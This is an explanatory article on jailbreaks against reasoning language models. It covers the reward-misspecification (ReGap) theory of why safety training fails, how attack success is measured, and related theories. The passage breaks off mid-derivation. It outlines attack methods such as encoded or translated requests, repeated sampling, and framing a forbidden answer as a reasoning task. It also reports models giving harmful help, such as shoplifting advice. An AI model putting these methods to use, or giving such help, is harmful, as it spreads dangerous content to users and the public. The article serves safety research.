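# Jailbreaks that exploit model reasoning, and the reward misspecification account of why they work

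## Safety training, reasoning models and jailbreaks

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. Companies that release these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse.

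Many current models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Some jailbreaks act on this reasoning, so that the model produces harmful content while solving a problem or deliberating. One explanation of why they work is reward misspecification, which Xie and colleagues set out in 2024. On this account, safety training leaves a reward that ranks harmful replies above safe ones on prompts the training did not cover. The account relies on a particular piece of training mathematics, and much of the evidence about it is reported as attack success rates, so both need explaining first.

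### Training a model to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of web pages, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 for the second goal in three steps, which recur in much of the later work, and called the result InstructGPT.

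In the first step the model learns to imitate example replies, which hired labellers wrote for a set of about 13,000 prompts. A developer who wants refusals puts refusals among the examples. The second step replaces writing with comparing. Labellers rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. The usual assumption about how such numbers relate to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

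$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward. If the two replies have equal rewards, this probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reply to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward therefore has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other replies to the same prompt.

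The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the objective, which is to choose the model's weights $\theta$ so that this quantity is as large as possible:

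$$J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

- $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is a reply.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own weights.
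- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training prompts and over the replies the model gives to them.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model before safety training. For InstructGPT it is the model as it stood after the first step.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.
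- $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward.

The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from. Without it, the model could drift towards odd replies that happen to score well, or collapse onto a few of them. The objective also has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

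where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Training, in other words, reweights what the reference model would have written anyway. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a refusal and a harmful answer, that the reference model gives each half the time, and that the refusal's reward is higher by $4\beta$. The refusal becomes $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the harmful answer, which keeps a probability of 1.8%. It never reaches zero. If the gap has the wrong sign, the same formula makes the harmful answer 55 times as likely as the refusal. And since the average runs over $\mathcal{D}$, the objective sets no target at all for prompts unlike those in the collection; what the model does there depends on how its training generalises.

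InstructGPT's training put helpfulness ahead of harm avoidance when the two conflicted, so it was not yet a model that refused requests in the present sense. Later developers used similar training methods with safety data. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's traditional approach as a binary decision to comply with or refuse a prompt, and call it brittle. In their example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a slightly more suspicious phrasing that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies a reply's safety score by its helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe reply gets a reward of zero however helpful it is.

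Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both. It aims at the same optimum because the solution above can be inverted. The probabilities of the trained model and the reference model determine the reward that the training in effect maximised, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

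### What reasoning models add

Chains of thought began as a prompting technique. Users found that a model did better on hard problems if they showed it worked examples or asked it to think step by step. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reason step by step without being asked. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), most of these models have no obvious structural difference from ordinary chat models. They differ in how they are trained, especially in what earns reward. An outcome reward gives one score to the whole output, while a process reward scores each step of the reasoning. A verifiable reward comes from a simple deterministic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution.

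In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to a pretrained model, with no example solutions to imitate. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, which was checked against the solution by a rule in mathematics and by test cases in programming. It earned another reward, weighted equally, for placing its reasoning inside designated tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning said. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew steadily longer.

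That experimental model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so the released DeepSeek-R1 went through further training stages. DeepSeek added explicit rewards for safety and helpfulness only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last round of reinforcement learning. The safety reward came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. It scored both the chain of thought and the answer, while the helpfulness reward covered only the answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, according to Yuan and colleagues. The model first learns to imitate chains of thought that refer to the safety policy, but during reinforcement learning the safety and helpfulness scores depend only on the prompt and the final response. The reasoning can therefore change in any way that doesn't affect the answer's score.

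### Disguised requests and exploited reasoning

In *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks that depend on careful wording from those that exploit the reasoning process. Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot to discuss a detective novel but never to name the murderer. One reader disguises a request for the name by writing it in a language missing from the publisher's training examples, which makes the request harder to recognise. Another reader openly asks the chatbot to check every suspect's alibi against the railway timetable in chapter three. A chatbot with a competent chain of thought will eliminate the suspects one by one and arrive at the name, so it produces the forbidden content by doing the task well.

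The line between jailbreaks that exploit reasoning and other jailbreaks is not sharp, because a disguised request also passes through a reasoning model's chain of thought. Wang, Liu and colleagues classify an attack that recasts requests as reasoning tasks under multi-turn conversation rather than exploited reasoning. Harmful text may also appear in the chain of thought but not in the answer, as when the chatbot writes the murderer's name while reasoning and then withholds it. The survey cites tests in which the thinking of reasoning models was often less safe than their final output, so the number of successful jailbreaks counted depends on whether the judge reads both.

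### How researchers measure success

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered under an attack. The requests usually come from a public benchmark. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, best known for its list of about 500 harmful instructions. Any reasonable attempt to carry one out counts as a success. The list is repetitive, with 24 entries that are requests for bomb-making instructions, and many studies use a subset of 50. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve images, and comes with a classifier trained to recognise the behaviours. It also fixes the length of the replies, because changing the length alone could shift success rates by up to 30% under older measures. *A StrongREJECT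 for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests chosen for their checkable answers, so that a judge can tell whether a reply gives real help or only sounds helpful.

Judges fall into two broad types. A keyword judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. A model judge is a language model or trained classifier that assesses the reply's content. StrongREJECT's judge scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing it is, rescales each rating to 0–1, and averages the two. A reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, while fluent nonsense with two ratings of 1 also scores zero.

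The choice of judge and the number of attempts can each change the result, even when the replies are identical. In the invented example below, a researcher tries one attack three times on each of five requests. "Empty" marks a reply with no refusal phrase and no useful content.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | refusal | harmful |
| B | refusal | empty | refusal |
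| C | harmful | empty | harmful |
| D | empty | empty | refusal |
| E | refusal | refusal | refusal |

The same fifteen replies give four different success rates, each correct for its judge and number of attempts. On first attempts alone, a keyword judge counts A, C and D as successes (60%), while an accurate model judge counts only C (20%). If one success in three attempts is enough, the rate is 80% with the keyword judge and 40% with the model judge.

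The gap between judges can be wider in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into little-used languages. They found a success rate of 96.0% with a keyword judge and 2.7% with a model judge applying StrongREJECT's criteria. They read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Souly and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On average, on a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48, while the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges came within about 0.01 of the human ratings. Keyword matching's ranking of the 17 attack methods also correlated negatively with the human ranking, so its scores don't support claims that one attack works better than another.

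Model judges also make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of them on the same human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. On a second dataset, which excluded refusals, more than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were labelled failures by humans. A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes for one model and undercounts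 them for the other.

If each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. The harmful answer with a 1.8% probability in the two-reply example above would have an 84% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. They also sampled 50 replies from Meta's Llama 2 to each of 160 unmodified prompts and reached a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for its best jailbreak on that model. The two studies used slightly different judges, and some of the 160 prompts were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on adult dating apps), which inflates both figures.

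Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 AdvBench requests and no attack applied. With one attempt per request, none of their three judges counted any successes for Llama 2. With 100 attempts per request, the keyword judge counted all 50 requests as successes and the StrongREJECT-style judge counted half, close to the 42% that the researchers estimated by reading the replies. The success rate of an attack that relies on many attempts is therefore evidence that the attack works only if it is higher than the rate from repeating the plain request.

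## Theory: jailbreaks as errors in the reward

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations, still used by researchers, for why safety training fails to stop jailbreaks. The first, competing objectives, is that safety can conflict with other things that training encourages, such as following instructions and continuing a text plausibly, and some prompts force the model to choose between them. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining draws on far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can handle many kinds of input for which it never saw an example of a refusal.

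To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and labelled the models' replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests when the prompt included harmless-looking instructions that conflicted with refusing, and none when those instructions were reversed. If mismatched generalization is real, some attacks should work better on more capable models. Encoded requests did, succeeding 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand them. Wei and colleagues call this "indirect confirmation" because the models were proprietary and they could not examine the training.

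They also argue that scale will not solve either problem. A larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict, since that objective penalises departures from the model before safety training. Coverage may even get worse, because safety training has to cover every new ability, such as solving a puzzle through a long chain of deductions. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, add a third category, lack of robustness, for kinds of harmful request that the safety data includes but with too few examples.

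### The reward that a trained model implies

Neither explanation provides a way to measure how badly safety training has failed on a particular prompt. Xie, Gao and colleagues proposed one in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. They treat all safety training as maximising some reward, work out what that reward must have been, and compare the reward for a safe reply with the reward for a harmful one.

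The starting point is the exact solution of the training objective, in which a factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$ reweights each reply's probability under the reference model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two of those replies. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding such a term to a reward does not change the trained model.

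This equation describes a model that has reached the exact optimum for a given reward. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the argument also works in reverse, for any fine-tuned model. If we define the reward of a model $\pi_\theta$ as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and substitute it into the exact solution, the exponential becomes $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference probabilities cancel, and $Z(x)$ equals one, leaving $\pi_\theta$ itself. Every fine-tuned model is therefore the exact optimum for some reward, even if its developers never used a reward or the training went badly wrong. The only requirement is that the reference model gives each reply a probability above zero.

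Xie and colleagues need this generality because companies train their models in several stages and outsiders usually have no access to the reward. They set $\beta$ aside, since it changes the scale of the rewards but not their order, and call what is left the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A reply that training made ten times as likely has an implicit reward of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, and one that training made a tenth as likely has an implicit reward of about −2.3.

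### Misspecification at a prompt

Let $y^+$ be a safe reply to a prompt $x$ and $y^-$ a harmful one, where people judge the safe reply to be better. Xie and colleagues call the reward misspecified at $x$ if it is higher for $y^-$ than for $y^+$. Their measure, ReGap, is the difference between the two implicit rewards:

$$\mathrm{ReGap} = \hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}$$

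ReGap is positive if training favoured the safe reply more than the harmful one, and negative if it did the opposite. Xie and colleagues use the difference between the two implicit rewards, rather than the harmful reply's alone, because an attack changes the prompt, and a new prompt can shift the rewards of all replies together. Subtracting one reward from the other removes that shared shift.

The definition applies to a prompt, but ReGap is calculated for a pair of replies, one a refusal and the other a harmful answer. A prompt has countless possible replies of each kind, so ReGap could be positive for one pair and negative for another. Under the definition, only values below zero mean misspecification, but Xie and colleagues also treat values "close to" zero as a sign of it, without saying how close.

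Xie and colleagues propose two causes of errors in the reward. The first is noise in the preference data. Labellers disagree and make mistakes, and a malicious labeller could mislabel replies on purpose. Xie and colleagues cite tests in which reward models ranked subtly different replies correctly less than 80% of the time. The second cause is that attackers use prompts unlike any in the training data, where nothing guarantees that the learned ranking still holds. This restates Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalization in terms of rewards. Wei and colleagues' other explanation, competing objectives, has no obvious place among Xie and colleagues' causes, and neither of their explanations covers noisy labels.

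### From the reward gap to the model's behaviour

ReGap describes what training changed, whereas a user gets a reply drawn from the trained model's probabilities. Rearranging the formula connects the two:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} \;=\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} \;+\; \mathrm{ReGap}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the safe reply over the harmful one under the trained model. It is zero if the two are equally likely and positive if the safe reply is more likely. The reference model sets the starting value, and training adds ReGap to it. The equation is an identity, so it holds for every prompt and every pair of replies, whatever caused the gap.

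The three invented cases below include the log-probability of each reply. A log-probability of −5 is a probability of 0.7%, and −40 is about 4 in a billion billion. Values this low are normal for a whole reply, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

| Case | Trained model (safe, harmful) | Reference model (safe, harmful) | Reference log-odds | ReGap | Trained log-odds |
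|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5, −40 | −20, −15 | −5 | +40 | +35 |
| 2 | −30, −12 | −22, −14 | −8 | −10 | −18 |
| 3 | −18, −12 | −30, −10 | −20 | +14 | −6 |

In Case 1, safety training worked. It raised the safe reply's log-probability by 15 and lowered the harmful reply's by 25, so the ReGap is 40. The reference model gave the harmful reply a higher probability than the safe one, while the trained model gives the safe reply a much higher probability.

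Case 2 is the failure Xie and colleagues have in mind. The reference model already assigned the harmful reply a higher probability than the safe one, and training widened the gap by lowering the safe reply's log-probability by 8 and raising the harmful reply's by 2.

In case 3, the reward correctly favours the safe reply. Training raised that reply's log-probability by 12 and lowered the harmful reply's by 2, giving a ReGap of +14. But the reference model favoured the harmful reply by 20, making it about 485 million times likelier than the safe one, and after training it is still about 400 times likelier. By the definition above, the reward is not misspecified, yet the jailbreak may well succeed. This may have happened with Llama 2. Xie and colleagues found positive gaps on all its attacked prompts, although a few of the attacks succeeded.

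A negative ReGap does not guarantee a jailbreak either. If the safe reply's natural log-probability under the reference model is 10 higher than the harmful reply's, and ReGap is −4, the reward is misspecified but the safe reply is still about 400 times as likely as the harmful one.

Case 3 can arise even if every label is right and training reaches its exact optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived the odds that perfect training would produce. In the present notation, their result is that

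$$\mathrm{ReGap} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the safe reply. Suppose that 95% of raters prefer it and that the reference log-odds are −20, as in Case 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, ReGap comes to 29 and the safe reply wins. With $\beta = 0.2$ it comes to only 14.7, which leaves the harmful reply about 200 times as likely as the safe one. The raters' preferences are the same in both versions. The only difference is how heavily the objective penalises departures from the reference model.

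Imperfect training makes the pattern more common. Chen and colleagues tested several preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, on widely used preference datasets. The models gave the preferred reply the higher probability less than 60% of the time, and direct preference optimization rarely reversed a wrong ranking in the reference model. This is because its loss depends on ReGap, not on the trained model's own log-odds. A pair with a ReGap of zero has a loss of 0.69. At $\beta = 0.5$, the pair in Case 3 has a loss of 0.0009, so further training on it changes almost nothing, even though the model still gives the harmful reply the higher probability. Chen and colleagues used general preference data, not jailbreak prompts, so their result makes Case 3 a plausible account of jailbreaks but does not show how many fit it.

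Competing objectives also fit the identity. A prompt can make the harmful reply such a natural continuation that the reference log-odds fall very low, and a reward strong enough for ordinary prompts no longer compensates. Wei and colleagues describe this kind of conflict when they blame the penalty for diverging from the base model. The pull of instruction-following is harder to place because it depends on the reference model. If the reference is the raw pretrained model, ReGap mixes the effect of instruction training with that of safety training. If the reference already follows instructions, the pull is part of the reference log-odds.

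The same arithmetic applies partway through a reply, with $x$ standing for everything written so far. If a reasoning model has already worked out most of a harmful solution in its chain of thought, stating the result may be by far the most likely continuation under the reference model, and only a large ReGap would prevent it. Whether training produces a ReGap that large depends partly on whether the reward covers the reasoning or only the answer.

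### Explanation or redescription

Mitchell and colleagues' construction yields an implicit reward for every fine-tuned model, even one damaged at random, so no experiment could find a fine-tuned model without one. This makes the reward account look circular. Researchers compute the implicit reward from the model's own probabilities. Saying that a model gave a harmful reply because its implicit reward favoured that reply therefore amounts to saying that training favoured the harmful reply over the safe one, which is close to the fact that needed explaining. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) raises the related difficulty that an observer who sees only a system's behaviour cannot know what goal it has learned, if any.

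The best reply is to defend ReGap as a measurement and drop the claim that it is a cause. It does more than restate that a jailbreak succeeded, because a jailbreak can succeed without a negative ReGap or fail with one. It also separates the tendencies the model had before training from the changes training made. The harmful reply ends up more likely in both Case 2 and Case 3, but a developer would respond to them differently, because more of the same training could make the problem worse in Case 2 and might help in Case 3.

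Some evidence also suggests that implicit rewards capture something more general than one model's output. Mitchell and colleagues computed the implicit reward of a small fine-tuned model and added it to the log-probabilities of a much larger pretrained model. Averaged over three model families, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and a large fine-tuned one. It also followed users' requests better than the large pretrained model alone. The change that training made to one model therefore carried over to another, which there would be no reason to expect if the implicit reward merely redescribed the first model's replies. But these experiments used ordinary questions and conversations, and the reward might not transfer under attack.

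This defence relies on the two proposed causes, noisy labels and missing prompts, to explain why jailbreaks work. Both are facts about the training data, which researchers can examine without looking at the model's behaviour. If they predict where ReGap is low, the account would explain something substantial about why jailbreaks work. A correlation between low ReGap and successful jailbreaks is much weaker support, because the identity partly guarantees it. ReGap is the trained model's log-odds minus the reference model's, so if the reference log-odds vary little from prompt to prompt, ReGap must track the trained model's preference for the harmful reply.

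### Misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals

The word "misspecification" raises a separate problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the usual meaning, that a reward is misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what its designers want. This definition applies to the reward used in training. The implicit reward instead summarizes how the trained model behaves, and a model can behave badly even though its training reward was right.

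Researchers call one such failure goal misgeneralization. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent played a video game that rewarded it only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward on every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that more varied training levels prevented the problem without any change to the reward.

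Shah and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, which is what the designers want, the design objective, which is what they actually train on, and the revealed objective, which is whatever best describes the resulting behaviour. Misspecification is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives. ReGap compares the behaviour directly with the ideal, so a negative value cannot show which mismatch is responsible. Xie and colleagues nevertheless attribute jailbreaks to the reward function used during alignment, which is a stronger claim than ReGap alone can support.

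It can be hard to tell whether a harmful answer comes from misgeneralization or from a fault in the reward. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful questions. If so, informative answers would have earned a high reward on nearly every training prompt, and the model may have misgeneralized by giving them even where its developers wanted something else. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labels for such questions were noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues left the question open. The two explanations closely match Xie and colleagues' two causes, because noisy labels are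 a fault in the reward, while failures on unfamiliar prompts may come from what the model learned from it.

A separate reward model can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. The simplest way to check is to use it to score the harmful and harmless replies to the jailbreak prompt. If the harmful reply scores higher, the training reward is misspecified for that prompt. If the reward model ranks the replies correctly while ReGap is negative, the language model has generalised wrongly from a sound reward. Developers who use direct preference optimization have no separate reward model, but they could train one on the same preference data.

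There is reason to expect the two rankings to differ. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared implicit rewards from direct preference optimization with explicit reward models trained on the same preferences. In one test, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another, the test replies came from different models than the training replies. The implicit rewards ranked replies less accurately in both tests. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why implicit rewards often generalise worse. None of these tests used jailbreaks, but they show that a poor implicit reward on unfamiliar prompts is weak evidence that the explicit reward is equally poor.

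Xie and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this objection. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training reward, and a user receives the same harmful reply whichever part failed. Both failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. A measure that covers both is useful for finding dangerous prompts but less useful for choosing a remedy. Better labels would correct a faulty reward, but a model that misgeneralised from correct labels needs training on a wider range of prompts.

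The distinction matters more as models become better at reasoning. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans using a model of its environment and a biased estimate of reward. Improving its model of the environment, which would usually reduce its mistakes, could do harm here because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, if a reasoning model has learned to answer informatively wherever safety training did not teach it otherwise, better reasoning could make its harmful answers more useful.

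### Jailbreaks without a wrong reward

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that jailbreaks remain possible as long as safety training reduces bad behaviour without removing it. Their argument requires no error in the reward. They describe a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

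The weight $\alpha$ may be tiny, but each new prompt changes it. By Bayes' rule, text more typical of $P_-$ than of $P_+$ shifts weight towards $P_-$. Suppose each sentence from $P_-$ raises the log-odds of $P_-$ by at least $d$ on average. (Wolf and colleagues write $\beta$ for $d$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the training objective.) Then about $\log(1/\alpha)/d$ sentences are enough to give the two parts equal weight, and a few more let $P_-$ dominate.

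The exact theorem uses a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Suppose that the average score of $P_-$ never rises above some negative level $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$n = \frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $d$ at 5 to 20. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, these ranges give prompts of two to eight sentences, even though $\alpha$ is at most about one in 66 million. The estimates are rough because nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the researchers used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They also studied traits such as agreeableness instead of compliance with harmful requests.

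Even filtering replies with a perfect reward would not prevent these attacks. In one extension of the theorem, the model writes $N$ replies and a filter picks the one with the best true behaviour score. An attacker then needs only $(\log N)/d$ more sentences, which is less than one for 100 replies and $d = 5$.

How much this proves depends on the mixture assumption. A model that ignores its prompt and writes something bad one time in a thousand has a probability of bad behaviour above zero, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no part of it stays bad once it has begun. The assumption is more plausible for real models, which do respond to their prompts, but it does not fit well if a model can recover after a bad passage or disregard part of its prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that incomplete removal of bad behaviour is dangerous for models that satisfy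 the assumption, but it remains uncertain how closely trained models do.

The usual safety training never brings a harmful reply's probability down to zero, so there is still some probability for a prompt to amplify. Wolf and colleagues also found that their estimate of $d$ was about five times larger for a safety-trained Llama model than for a pretrained one. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so a prompt needs fewer sentences to bring it out than its rarity would suggest.

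Their mechanism leads to a different prediction about ReGap. Suppose safety training only reduces $\alpha$ and leaves both parts unchanged. A long enough adversarial prompt then drives the trained model and the reference model towards the same ill-behaved part, so their probabilities converge and ReGap shrinks towards zero without becoming negative. For example, let $P_-$ give a harmful reply 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and let $P_+$ do the reverse. If a prompt raises the weight of $P_-$ to 99% in the trained model and 99.99% in the reference model, the trained model is about eight times as likely to give the harmful reply as the safe one, yet ReGap is +0.09. A strict cut-off at zero would class this as a failure without misspecification, while under Xie and colleagues' looser wording it would support their account. In their tests, gaps under attack fell to around zero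 on most models, with nearly half below it, so both mechanisms could be at work.

### What would count against the account

A fair test needs a fixed cut-off and a reference model chosen in advance. In Case 2, ReGap was −10. It becomes +5 if the trained model and both replies stay the same but the reference model's log-probabilities are −35 for the safe reply and −12 for the harmful one. The trained model's behaviour hasn't changed. A researcher who chose the reference model or the pair of replies after seeing the results could make almost any jailbreak look like misspecification.

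Once these choices are settled, the account could fail in three ways. Most successful jailbreaks might turn out to have clearly positive gaps, which would mean that safety training usually shifted the model towards the safe reply, but not far enough. ReGap might predict success no better than the trained model's log-odds of a safe reply, in which case the comparison with the reference model would add nothing. This is a harder test than comparing ReGap with the probability of the harmful reply alone, which ignores how likely the safe reply is. Finally, the developers' reward models might consistently rank the replies correctly at prompts with negative gaps. The error would then lie in how the language model generalised, not in the reward it was trained on.

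The most direct test is for developers to correct noisy labels, or add safety data for a kind of prompt that training had missed, and retrain the same model with everything else unchanged. If the account is right, ReGap should rise on new prompts of that kind, and attacks using them should succeed less often. If neither happened after a substantial correction, noisy labels and missing prompts would not explain those jailbreaks, however negative their gaps were.

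## Theory: rewards that score only the answer

Xie and colleagues' account gives each reply a single reward. With reasoning models, however, developers often score only the answer and not the chain of thought. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning as a Weapon*, a paper they have since revised and retitled, argue that this practice leaves models open to jailbreaks that work through their reasoning. They split the probability of an answer over the routes that lead to it:

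$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ a reasoning path and $y$ the answer. The first factor is how often the model takes a path, and the second is how often that path ends in $y$. If a model takes one path 30% of the time and that path ends in refusal 90% of the time, it contributes 27 percentage points to the total probability of refusing. The equation is a rule of probability and holds for any model. Very different mixtures of paths can add up to the same total, and the argument depends on this.

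Lin and colleagues use "path" to mean any course the model's processing takes, observable or not, so they apply the argument to ordinary chat models too. In a reasoning model, the path is the chain of thought, which developers can read and could score.

### The three training objectives

Supervised training raises the log-probability of an example reply $y^*$. By the equation above, this is the logarithm of a sum over paths, and its gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) is

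$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x,y^*)\,\nabla\log\big[\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The weight $\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y^*)$ is the share of the model's $y^*$ replies that come after reasoning path $z$. If half of the model's refusals come after unsafe reasoning, unsafe reasoning gets half of the weight.

Reinforcement learning maximises the average of $r(x,y)$, in which $z$ does not appear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, use a reward of this kind. It is 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request, 1 for a safe answer to a harmless request that does not refuse it, and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues leave out the penalty for departing from the reference model, but including it makes their point more exact. If the penalty covers the chain of thought as well as the answer, the exact solution of the training objective gives

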